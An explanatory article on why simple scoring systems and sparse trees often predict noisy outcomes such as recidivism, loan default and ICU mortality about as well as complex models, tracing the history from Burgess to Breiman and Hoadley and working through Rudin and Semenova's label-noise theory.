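# When simple models match complex ones: outcome noise in predicting recidivism, loan default and clinical outcomes

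## What are noisy outcomes, simple models and complex models?

Courts, lenders and hospitals use statistical models to estimate a person's risk of an event, such as being arrested again after release from prison, missing loan payments for a long time, or dying in intensive care. A model calculates this risk from features, which are facts on the person's record. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others combine hundreds of decision trees or many thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can follow their calculations by hand. Analysts have long tended to assume that the larger models must predict better, and that a court or hospital must therefore give up some accuracy to get a model it can check.

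Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Lesia Semenova, who worked on the theory with her there, dispute this. They argue that a simple model can usually predict noisy outcomes about as well as a complex one. Reoffending and loan default are noisy because they depend partly on events that no record contains, and a more complex model cannot recover those events from the features.

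### Three prediction tasks

The data in all three fields are tabular. Each person has a row, each feature has a named column, and a last column holds the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened within a stated period and 0 otherwise.

A typical recidivism record comes from a forecasting contest held in 2021 by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. *Putting the results into context*, the contest's rules and codebook, covers more than 25,000 people who left Georgia prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015. The columns include age group, education, type of offense, years in prison and the number of earlier arrests of each kind. One row might describe a man aged 23 to 27 who served one to two years for a property offense and has four earlier felony arrests. The outcome is whether the person was arrested again, for a felony or a misdemeanor, within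 three years of starting supervision.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses records of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, supplied them for a public competition. Each record has 23 features from credit-bureau files, such as the number of recent credit inquiries and the share of revolving credit in use. The outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments at any time in the 24 months after the account opened.

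In medicine the window is often shorter. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, predicted death in hospital using measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care: age, highest heart rate, lowest blood pressure, urine output and several dozen other items.

### Models that fit on a page, and models that do not

Logistic regression is the plain linear model for such data. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total *S*, which can be any number, into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*S*)).

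A scoring system has the same form but uses only a few features, each weighted by a small whole number of points. One example, cited in *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), is the CHADS2 score for stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) fitted a three-item system to records from Broward County, Florida. A defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more earlier misdemeanor charges, and one for any charge in the past three years. The predicted risk of a new charge within two years is 1/(1 + e^(−(score − 2))), which is 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

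In a sparse additive model, each feature contributes through its own curve or step function, so that *S* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … over a small number of features or steps. Chen and colleagues' credit model has a step function for a rating called the external risk estimate. An applicant with a rating below 64 gets 1.799 points, and the points fall step by step to −1.094 for a rating of 81 or more. Additive models and scoring systems overlap. Wang and colleagues' scoring system for Kentucky, for example, gives a defendant one point at two earlier arrests, another at three and another at five, which is a step function with whole-number values. An additive model cannot express an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The explainable boosting machine, a well-known related model, allows a few interactions between pairs of features, but it generally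 uses too many features to count as sparse.

Decision trees consist almost entirely of interactions. A tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each end point, or leaf, carries one prediction. The first question in a small tree for parole might be whether the person has five or more earlier arrests. If not, the next question might be whether he is under 25. A sparse tree has few leaves. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows a tree for the FICO data with seven leaves.

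The complex models in the comparisons are mostly built from the same parts in much larger numbers. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, add up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. For example, the first tree might give a borrower a rough score, and the next might correct it for borrowers with many recent inquiries. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random resample of the data, so a patient's risk might be the mean of 500 estimates. A neural network computes many weighted sums of the features, passes each through a nonlinear function and feeds the results into another layer of sums. Rudin and colleagues' comparison on the FICO data includes a neural network with eight layers.

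The most direct way to distinguish simple models from complex ones is by size. Zhu and colleagues count coefficients in linear and additive models and splits in all the trees of a tree-based model. A linear model can be large by that count, so Wang and colleagues classed logistic regression with many nonzero weights as hard to interpret. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and well-optimized trees. The difference between linear and additive models matters for a feature such as age. A linear model must change the score by the same amount for every additional year, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that shape with two or three steps. A researcher who compares boosted trees only with plain logistic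 regression has therefore not tested simple models in Rudin's sense.

### Outcome noise and the best possible prediction

Two people with identical records can have different outcomes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a released prisoner who may or may not find a new job and a patient whose genes interact with his diet in ways nobody can foresee. Outcome noise is the part of the outcome that stays uncertain even to someone who knows every recorded feature. A fuller record might remove some of it.

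Label error, unlike outcome noise, is a wrong entry in the outcome column, such as an arrest that a clerk attaches to the wrong person. Better record-keeping would correct label error but would not reduce outcome noise. For recidivism, the distinction depends on what the column is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues counted only charges that ended in conviction in Kentucky, but any charge in Broward County. A burglar whom the police never catch is recorded as a 0 in both places. That entry is correct if the model is meant to predict charges, but it is a label error if the model is meant to predict crime. Semenova and colleagues' mathematics treats both outcome noise and label error as labels that flip at random, so evidence of "label noise" in their sense does not by itself show that outcomes are unpredictable.

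Outcome noise sets a minimum error for every model. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of people with record *x* who go on to have the outcome. The best yes-or-no guess for them is whichever result is more common, and it is wrong for a share min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*)). The average of that share over the whole population is the irreducible error, or Bayes error. Nobody can observe *p*(*x*) directly in real data, because each person lives through the period only once. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates company defaults using a known rule, which includes a random adjustment that never appears in the record, so the true probabilities can be calculated. One fictional healthcare business, for example, has a 12.3% chance of defaulting within a year. The best guess is that it will not default, and that guess is wrong for 12.3% of companies with the same record.

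A small example gives the floor for a whole population. Suppose that it consists of three equally large groups with true risks of 10%, 40% and 70%, and that the features reveal a person's group and nothing else of use. Out of 100 people from each group, the expected results are these:

| True risk | Have the outcome | Do not | Best guess | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | no | 90 |
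| 40% | 40 | 60 | no | 60 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | yes | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | | 220 |

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, here 220 out of 300, or 73%. The other 27% is the irreducible error. A neural network of any size would do no better on average, because the features do not distinguish the 40 people in the middle group who will have the outcome from the 60 who will not.

The AUC instead measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 120 × 180 = 21,600 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without. In 14,100 pairs, the person with the outcome is in the higher-risk group. In another 5,400, both people are in the same group and tie, so these count as 2,700. The best possible AUC is therefore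 (14,100 + 2,700)/21,600, or 0.78.

This ceiling depends on how widely people's true risks differ. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were their true probabilities of the outcome, so no other scores could predict better. The AUC was 0.83 when risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but only 0.67 when they followed a bell curve around the middle of that range. An AUC of 0.7 alone therefore can't show whether a model is poor or the outcome is too noisy for any model to do better. Telling these cases apart requires at least comparing models on the same data.

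### Other ways to judge a prediction

Accuracy and AUC don't measure whether the predicted risks are correct. If a model halved every risk in the example, to 5%, 20% and 35%, the ranking and the AUC of 0.78 would not change, but twice as many people would have the outcome as the model predicted. Such a model lacks calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A calibrated model can still be useless for telling people apart, as when it gives everyone the average risk of 40%.

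The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), so lower is better. In the example, the true risks score 0.18, the halved risks 0.235 and the uniform 40% prediction 0.24. Even a forecaster who knows the true risks cannot average below 0.18, so the Brier score has a noise floor too.

All these figures should come from people whose outcomes were not used to fit the model. A flexible model can overfit, which means it reproduces chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. Suppose a rule for the three groups predicts each new person's outcome by copying that of one past person from the same group. It is right every time on the past cases it copies from, but only 64% of the time on new ones, nine percentage points below the ceiling. Analysts guard against overfitting with cross-validation. They divide the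 data into, say, five parts, fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. They can also use regularization, which penalizes complexity during fitting.

Chance still affects the comparison when models are tested on new people. Dai and colleagues point out that measured accuracy can exceed the theoretical ceiling because a finite test set happens to contain favorable outcomes. With 100 people from each of the three groups, the measured accuracy of the best possible rule has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. It will often score 71% or 75%, so a one-point lead in a test of that size is weak evidence that one model is better.

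### The claim

Rudin's wording has varied in strength. In an April 2026 keynote hosted by INFORMS, an operations-research society, she described the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as often simply wrong, according to the society's report, *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026). Her 2025 essay is more exact, referring to "most" tabular problems with noisy outcomes. Its argument depends on there being enough noise and on simple functions approximating the complex ones well. She also excludes trees built with CART, a 1984 method that chooses splits by rules of thumb rather than optimizing the tree as a whole.

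The claim is that on most tabular problems with substantial outcome noise, at least one simple model, well fitted to the same features, predicts new cases about as accurately as the best complex model, and that the noise is a large part of the reason. Head-to-head tests directly measure whether the models are about equally accurate, but they give much less evidence about the cause, because models can also tie where there is hardly any noise. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, on which almost every method does well because the classes are far apart.

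A low ceiling for every model also doesn't show that a simple model reaches it. The 73% in the three-group example depends only on the risks. It would be the same whether a person's group depended on age, which two cut-offs could capture, or on a complicated combination of twenty features, which a small model might miss. Dai and colleagues' simulated defaults are both noisy and non-additive. In a recession, dependence on a few large customers cuts a simulated company's cash flow by an amount that differs between sectors.

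The shortfall can be large even with two features. Suppose borrowers divide evenly among the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, and the risk of default is 70% for those with exactly one feature and 10% for everyone else. The best possible rule is right 80% of the time. A scoring system that adds points for each feature and applies a cut-off can be right at most 70% of the time, because it cannot place both groups with exactly one feature above the cut-off and the other two groups below it. A decision tree with four leaves reaches 80%.

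## Who first found that simple rules do as well?

The earliest evidence comes from research on parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released from three Illinois prisons. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes the method. Burgess sorted the men by 21 items on their records, including type of offense, nationality and number of associates. A man got one point for every item that placed him in a category with a below-average rate of parole violation. Burgess then added up the points without weighting them. His table for 1,000 of the men reads:

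| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

These figures imply an AUC of about 0.79, which is somewhat inflated because Burgess assigned the points using the same men's outcomes. The score was much less useful as a yes-or-no forecast. Most men with six points or fewer violated parole, but most men at every higher score did not. Predicting violation for the first group and success for the rest gives 243 errors. Predicting success for everyone gives 285, so the score offers an improvement of 15%. Schuessler reports an average improvement of 16% across 22 published tables of this kind.

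Burgess compared his score with human judgment. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the results for two prison psychiatrists, who were allowed to answer "uncertain". When they predicted that a man would keep his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they predicted a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. Burgess predicted success for everyone with at least ten points and violation for the rest. He was right in 86% of his predictions of success and 51% of his predictions of violation, and he made a prediction for every man.

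Researchers had no complex model to compare with the score, but they could test whether a more careful score did better. In 1931, George Vold used 1,192 Minnesota cases to weight each item by how well it separated violators from the rest. The weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.92, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. Lloyd Ohlin later found that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21. Schuessler explained the modest results by saying that prison records held no items that sharply separated violators from the rest. If so, better information could still have improved the forecasts.

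### Equal weights and the flat maximum

Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, made the general case against careful weighting in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He predicted how faculty would rate 111 graduate students from three facts known at admission: a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Predictions from a linear model with fitted weights, tested by cross-validation, correlated 0.38 with the ratings. When Dawes put the three facts on a common scale and added them, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments correlated only 0.19, though that figure is based on 23 students.

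Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at judging which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them. He cited Einhorn's study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did. Dawes reported in a separate talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that even random weights beat human judges as long as each had the right sign.

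Equal weights beat fitted ones partly because the sample was small. Dawes wrote that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones. Half of his 111 students gives about 18 per predictor, so his fitted model was near that threshold. A sample of 10,000 borrowers would be large enough to remove this disadvantage.

The other reason applies to samples of any size. Near the best set of weights, predictions barely change when the weights do, which statisticians call the flat maximum. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a short derivation. It assumes that every predictor has been rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the weights are zero or positive and sum to 1. Let *w* be the weighted sum of the predictors and *v* their plain average. Each predictor has an average correlation with all the predictors, including itself.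 The covariance of *v* and *w* is a weighted mean of these averages, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Neither *v* nor *w* can have a standard deviation above 1, so if that smallest average is positive, the correlation between *v* and *w* is at least as large.

If three predictors all correlate 0.5 with one another, the minimum is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67. Most weightings give a much higher value. For instance, weights in the ratio 3:2:1 give a score that correlates 0.98 with the plain average.

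This derivation doesn't use the outcome, so the flat maximum holds for predictable outcomes as well as noisy ones. It explains why linear scores resemble one another, but not why a linear score would match a forest or a neural network, which can also use interactions.

### Diminishing returns

In 1993 the computer scientist Robert Holte compared one-feature rules with C4.5, then a leading program for growing decision trees. Each rule divided a single feature into ranges and made one prediction for each range. On most of the data sets, the rules were only about three percentage points less accurate than C4.5. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, recalls that nobody had suspected this, and gives later results for trees with two levels of questions. On one of 15 data sets, accuracy was 55.5% with no questions, 85.5% with one level and 84.2% with two. On four others, the second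 level added between 9 and 21 points, more than the first had. Holte did not propose an explanation for why simple rules did so well. He advised starting with the simplest rule and adding complexity only if the results were unacceptable, since nobody can tell beforehand how well a simple rule will do.

Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London who had worked on credit scoring, proposed reasons why simple rules do as well. He picked ten data sets at random and compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, with the lowest he could find in the literature. On records of diabetes, always guessing the more common result was wrong for 35.0% of people, the linear method for 22.1% and the best method for 19.8%. The linear method thus achieved 85% of the best method's improvement over guessing, the lowest share among the ten data sets.

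Hand's main explanation is that predictors overlap. If each predictor has correlation *τ* with the outcome and *ρ* with every other predictor, the share of the outcome's variance that *d* predictors leave unexplained is 1 − *dτ*²/(1 + (*d* − 1)*ρ*). When both correlations are 0.5, the first predictor explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. Hand argued that successive refinements of a model bring smaller and smaller gains in the same way, and that irreducible error limits any further gains.

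He also argued that the small late gains often disappear once a model is in use, because the population changes. Using data on a UK bank's two-year personal loans from 1993 to 1997, he fitted a linear model and a tree to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers and applied both to later ones. The tree's errors were less costly at first, but its lead was shrinking by about the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have started using either model until about that point, because it would have had to wait two years for the first loans to end.

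Hand also recommended simpler models when labels are unreliable. If a fraction *δ* of each class has the wrong label, a true risk *p* appears as (1 − *δ*)*p* + *δ*(1 − *p*). With 5% label error, a risk of 90% appears as 86% and a risk of 10% appears as 14%. The differences a model has to learn become smaller, so its finer details are harder to estimate. Rudin and Semenova later made a similar argument from noise. Hand added that the definition of the outcome can be arbitrary. A lender that counts three months of arrears as default might later prefer four, and a model tuned closely to the old definition would lose some of its value.

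Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted that older methods often come close in error rate, partly because some error is irreducible. He added that comparing error rates is less informative because a yes-or-no guess needs only to fall on the right side of 50%. A model that estimates a 90% risk as 55% makes the same guess as one that estimates it correctly, so flexible models might still rank people better or give more accurate probabilities. Friedman also compared errors as a ratio. On six of Hand's ten data sets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on one it made nearly six times as many. He did not accept that drift favors older methods, because analysts can regularize modern ones as heavily as they like.

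In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) conceded that the newer methods were real advances, and thought that he and Friedman disagreed partly because they worked in different fields. Populations shift quickly in credit scoring and fraud detection, and probably less in the scientific and engineering problems Friedman had cited. Hand also suggested that adding well-chosen new variables would usually improve predictions more than changing the method.

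### Breiman, Hoadley and the Fat Scorecard

Five years earlier, the same journal had published a more direct dispute over whether accuracy requires complexity. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman, a co-creator of CART who had recently developed random forests, urged statisticians to judge models by their predictions on new cases instead of assuming a formula for how the data arose. He believed that simple models generally could not be the most accurate, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

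His evidence included a comparison of CART trees with forests on ten data sets. The error rate for recognizing letters of the alphabet fell from 12.4% with a tree to 3.4% with a forest, but on diabetes data it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. We would expect this difference if noisy outcomes leave complex models little to gain. However, a high error rate did not always go with a small gain. In classifying types of glass, the forest's error rate was 22.0%, which was still 8.4 points lower than the tree's.

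Bruce Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, the company now called FICO. In a comment printed with Breiman's article, he wrote that the company's credit models were both accurate and interpretable. Since the 1960s, its engineers had divided customers into segments with a small tree and fitted an additive scorecard to each segment. While looking for something better, Hoadley fitted one additive scorecard to all customers by logistic regression, choosing from 36 characteristics. To his surprise, every version with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on the test sample. He kept the version with 27, which had 162 weights.

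Hoadley was sure the scorecard was missing interactions, so he added adjustments for overlapping groups of customers. None improved the test results. A colleague had already built a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Hoadley suggested that some characteristics were serving as proxies for the missing interactions. He also noted that each characteristic was already a nonlinear summary of the raw data, which made the scorecard a kind of neural network.

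Hoadley called his model the Fat Scorecard because it used more characteristics than a typical Fair, Isaac scorecard, which had only about 15. It beat a thinner version on all four test samples, including three taken one, two and three years later. His results support additive models over neural networks, but they also show a larger additive model beating a smaller one, even as the population changed.

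Hoadley did not claim that the scorecard would do as well on every data set. He expected a contest with Breiman to go back and forth, because whoever saw the other's result could build a model to beat it.

In his rejoinder, Breiman wrote that progress in the field showed that "the Fair, Isaac algorithm is an exception". He said that accuracy was the priority in credit rating and that interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a computer scientist at a money-management company who predicted stock prices with large neural networks. To satisfy clients, the computer scientist fitted trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees instead. Breiman offered no results on credit data, so the exchange did not settle whether Hoadley's scorecard was unusual.

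### Rudin's reading, and the question left open

Rudin's 2025 essay sides with Hoadley, whose result she calls "not the exception, but the norm". In her account, Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared two extremes. Statisticians fitted plain linear models, machine-learning researchers built forests and neural networks, and few people worked on models that were both accurate and readable. Breiman tried to fill the gap with CART, but the B he gave trees reflected CART's rules of thumb, which might have missed a better tree of the same size. The computers of 1984 could not search for one. On this reading, part of the apparent advantage of complex models came from poorly fitted simple ones.

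Hoadley's evidence supports her claim about additivity better than her claim about size. A scorecard with 162 weights is much larger than one that fits on an index card, and his company's more sophisticated products had 10 to 20 segments and used up to 100 characteristics.

From 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' trouble tickets and records of underground cables dating back to the 1880s. Here too, boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could understand the logistic models, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data.

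In 2019 Rudin made a general case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow. Explaining one usually means producing a simpler account of its outputs afterwards, as the money manager did with his trees. Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for a model people can understand in the first place, and that for many problems such a model is no less accurate.

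That argument relied on an observed pattern whose cause was still unclear. The flat maximum applies only to linear scores. Drift cannot explain why models perform about equally on test cases from the same period as the training data, as Hoadley's scorecard and the neural network did. Irreducible error does not explain why a simple model comes close to the best possible accuracy. Rudin writes that she and her collaborators spent several years trying to understand the mathematics behind the pattern.

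## How does outcome noise shrink the advantage of complex models?

Outcome noise shrinks the differences in error between simple and complex models, makes the better model harder to identify from a limited sample, and gives a fixed penalty on complexity more influence on the choice of model. Semenova, Rudin and their colleagues developed this argument in two papers, building on results about label noise that go back to the 1980s.

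### Smaller gaps between models

The simplest version starts with a clean label for each person. Chance then flips every label with the same probability *r*, which is below one half. Let *e* be a model's clean error, the share of clean labels it gets wrong. The model can disagree with a person's final label in two ways. Either it was wrong about the clean label and the label stayed the same, which has probability (1 − *r*)*e*, or it was right and the label flipped, which has probability *r*(1 − *e*). Adding these gives

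noisy error = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*e*

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this identity to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the uniform model of label noise in 1988. When we subtract one model's noisy error from another's, the constant *r* cancels, so the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*. With *r* = 0.3, for example, models with clean errors of 10% and 14% have noisy errors of 34% and 35.6%, so the better model's lead shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6.

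The identity also applies to a rule that ignores the features. If half of the people have the outcome, always guessing "no" is wrong 50% of the time both before and after the flips. The simpler model improves on this guess by 36 percentage points before the flips and 14.4 after, and the complex model by 40 before and 16 after. In both cases, the simpler model achieves 90% of the complex model's improvement. Uniform noise therefore makes the models look closer in percentage points, but it doesn't give the simpler model a larger share of what can be predicted.

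The AUC shrinks toward 0.5 in the same way. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved this for a single feature in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, and the result also applies to a model's score. In a large data set with equal numbers of each outcome, flipping a fraction *r* of the outcomes multiplies the expected distance between the AUC and 0.5 by 1 − 2*r*. With 15% flips, an AUC of 0.80 falls to 0.71 and an AUC of 0.70 falls to 0.64. Boner and colleagues added 15% flips to nine recidivism and financial data sets, after removing features that were far more predictive than the rest. Of the 109 remaining features, the number with an AUC within 0.05 of the best rose from 15 to 27.

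In real data, the flip rate varies from person to person because some people's futures are more predictable than others'. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) gives a way to extend the identity to this case. We can treat the best guess for each record as its clean label. A person with true risk *p* then has a "flipped" outcome with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), and each departure from the best guess raises the expected error by 1 − 2 min(*p*, 1 − *p*) = |2*p* − 1|. For example, if the true risk is 60%, predicting "yes" is wrong for 40 people in 100 and predicting "no" is wrong for 60, so the worse guess adds 20 errors. At a risk of 90% it adds 80, and at 50% it adds none.

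Suppose that a simple rule and a complex rule agree on 900 of 1,000 people. The other 100 each have a true risk of 60%, and the complex rule predicts "yes" for them while the simple rule predicts "no". On average, the complex rule will be correct for 60 of them and the simple rule for 40. The complex rule makes the better prediction for a tenth of the population, but its overall accuracy is only two percentage points higher. If those 100 people had been certain to have the outcome, its accuracy would have been ten points higher.

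Among these 1,000 people, the complex rule has an expected lead of 20 people, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a conventional significance test would detect the lead only about half the time.

### Less reliable estimates

Semenova and colleagues describe a "path" from noise to simpler models. Noise raises the variance of a model's loss, which makes training error a less reliable guide to error on new cases. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation then chooses from a smaller class of models. The last step concerns the share of good models in that smaller class.

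Their Theorem 2 covers the variance. A model's loss on one person is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the variance of the loss is the noisy error multiplied by one minus the noisy error. Substituting the identity gives

variance = (1 − 2*r*)²*e*(1 − *e*) + *r*(1 − *r*)

which rises with *r* as long as the model does better than a coin toss. For a model with a clean error of 10%, the variance is 0.09 without flips and 0.224 with 30% flips. In a test on 1,000 people, the standard deviation of the measured error rises from 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. Semenova and colleagues proved similar results for flip rates that differ between people, provided that every rate rises by the same amount, and for two bell-shaped groups that move closer together.

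Theorem 4 connects this variance to overfitting. It concerns the Rashomon set, which here means all models in a class whose true error is within a chosen margin of the best. If the set contains *M* models and the sample contains *n* people, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* every model in the set satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3*n*) ln(*M*/*δ*) + √[(2*σ*²/*n*) ln(*M*/*δ*)]

where *σ*² is the largest loss variance in the set. Take 10,000 models, 2,000 people and *δ* = 0.05. If the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.224, the limit on the right rises from 3.7 to 5.6 percentage points.

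A higher bound on the gap does not prove that the gap itself is larger. Semenova and colleagues offer the bound as motivation, since nobody can calculate it without knowing the whole population. The variance also cannot exceed 0.25, and a model with an error of 30% already has a variance of 0.21, so there is little room for an increase when a task is already noisy.

The shrinking gap between models matters more than the increase in variance. The sample needed to tell two models apart grows with the variance and falls with the square of the gap between them. In the example with 30% flips, the variance rises by a factor of 2.5, but the squared gap falls by a factor of 6.25.

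The same factor appears in a sample-size formula that Diochnos also takes from Angluin and Laird. Suppose that a class contains *H* models, one of which matches every clean label. An analyst who picks the model with the fewest disagreements in the noisy sample will get a clean error below *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if the sample size is at least

*n* = 2 ln(2*H*/*δ*) / [*ε*²(1 − 2*r*)²]

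Setting *ε* and *δ* to 5% gives these sample sizes:

| Models in the class | No flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,500 | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 87,500 |

Label noise multiplies the number of extra cases needed to search a larger class of models. Searching the larger class takes about 5,500 more cases when the labels are clean and 34,500 more when 30% of them are flipped. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a smaller sample will often be enough in practice.

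Statistics textbooks describe a similar trade-off for parameters, the numbers that a model estimates from data. In an ordinary linear regression, *k* extra parameters add about *σ*²*k*/*n* to the expected squared error on new cases, where *σ*² is now the noise variance of the outcome. The extra parameters improve predictions only if they capture enough real structure to reduce the error by more than that amount. For a yes-or-no outcome with a risk of 30%, the noise variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

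Suppose that 200 extra parameters would lower the Brier score by 0.005 if we knew their exact values. With a noise variance of 0.21, estimating them from 2,000 records raises the score by 0.21 × 200/2,000 = 0.021, so the larger model predicts worse. With 250,000 records, estimating them raises the score by only 0.00017, and nearly all of the benefit remains. The two models predict equally well at 8,400 records. If the noise variance were only 0.05, they would predict equally well at 2,000.

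This part of the argument is therefore much stronger for a few thousand parolees than for 250,000 borrowers. The size of the model also matters. With 250,000 records, the loss from 25,000 extra parameters would be 0.021, the same as from 200 extra parameters with 2,000 records.

Semenova and colleagues tested the analyst's response to noise on four real data sets. They flipped labels at rates from 0 to 25%, drawing 25 sets of flips at each rate. When they kept the tree depth that suited the original labels, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened as the flip rate rose. When they instead used cross-validation to choose a CART tree's depth at each rate, the chosen depth fell as noise increased. So did the number of trees chosen for boosted models, which ranged from 5 to 150, though a boosted model with fewer trees may still be far too large to read.

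### A heavier penalty on size

Many methods for building simple models minimize the error rate plus a penalty for complexity. For a sparse decision tree, the penalty might be *λ* for each leaf. If *λ* = 0.01, the method adds a leaf only if it raises accuracy by more than one percentage point. Theorem 1 of Boner and colleagues shows how uniform flips change this choice.

Let *R* be the model's complexity, such as its number of leaves. On noisy data the analyst minimizes

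*r* + (1 − 2*r*)*e* + *λR*

The constant *r* is the same for every model, so dropping it does not affect which one is best. Dividing by the positive number 1 − 2*r* does not affect this either, and leaves

*e* + [*λ*/(1 − 2*r*)]*R*

Fitting noisy labels with penalty *λ* is therefore equivalent to fitting clean labels with the larger penalty *λ*/(1 − 2*r*). With *λ* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.3, the effective penalty is 0.025. An extra leaf must raise clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points instead of one, because the flips shrink a clean gain of 2.5 points to a noisy gain of one. The proof works for any class of models and any measure of complexity.

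In the following invented example, the table gives the clean error of the best tree of each size and the quantity that the analyst minimizes, error plus 0.01 per leaf:

| Leaves | Clean error | Error plus penalty, no flips | Error plus penalty, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 16.0% | 0.190 | **0.394** |
| 4 | 14.0% | 0.180 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 12.5% | **0.175** | 0.400 |
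| 6 | 12.0% | 0.180 | 0.408 |

The analyst would choose five leaves with clean labels and three with noisy ones. The three-leaf tree's error is 3.5 points higher than the five-leaf tree's on clean labels and 1.4 points higher on noisy ones. Boner and colleagues prove that whenever noise changes the size of the best penalized model, the new choice is smaller and has a higher clean error. The theorem explains why analysts who penalize complexity will choose smaller models on noisy data, and compression explains why they lose little by it, but neither result shows that the loss is zero.

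Boner and colleagues tested the theorem on four recidivism and four credit data sets. They chose a penalty *λ* for each data set by cross-validation on the original labels and kept it fixed while they flipped labels at 51 rates from 0 to 30%. At each rate *r*, they combined 250 noisy copies of the training data and fitted a single tree with GOSDT, a program that searches for the best sparse tree as a whole. They then compared its size with that of a tree fitted to the original labels with the penalty *λ*/(1 − 2*r*). The table gives the starting numbers of leaves. According to their conference slides, trees of these sizes match the accuracy of black-box models.

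| Data set | Records used | Penalty per leaf | Leaves, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam recidivism | 20,000 | 0.0011 | 7 |
| Broward County recidivism | 1,954 | 0.0038 | 9 |
| COMPAS recidivism | 6,907 | 0.0077 | 5 |
| National Institute of Justice | 16,264 | 0.0011 | 10 |
| Australian credit | 640 | 0.0079 | 5 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.0077 | 4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 18,040 | 0.0112 | 5 |
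| FICO | 10,459 | 0.0023 | 5 |

As the flip rate rose, the trees shrank much as the theorem predicts. The German credit tree ended up with a single leaf, which gives everyone the same prediction, while the FICO tree lost only one of its five leaves. Accuracy on test cases with the original labels barely changed, so the lost leaves had added little to it.

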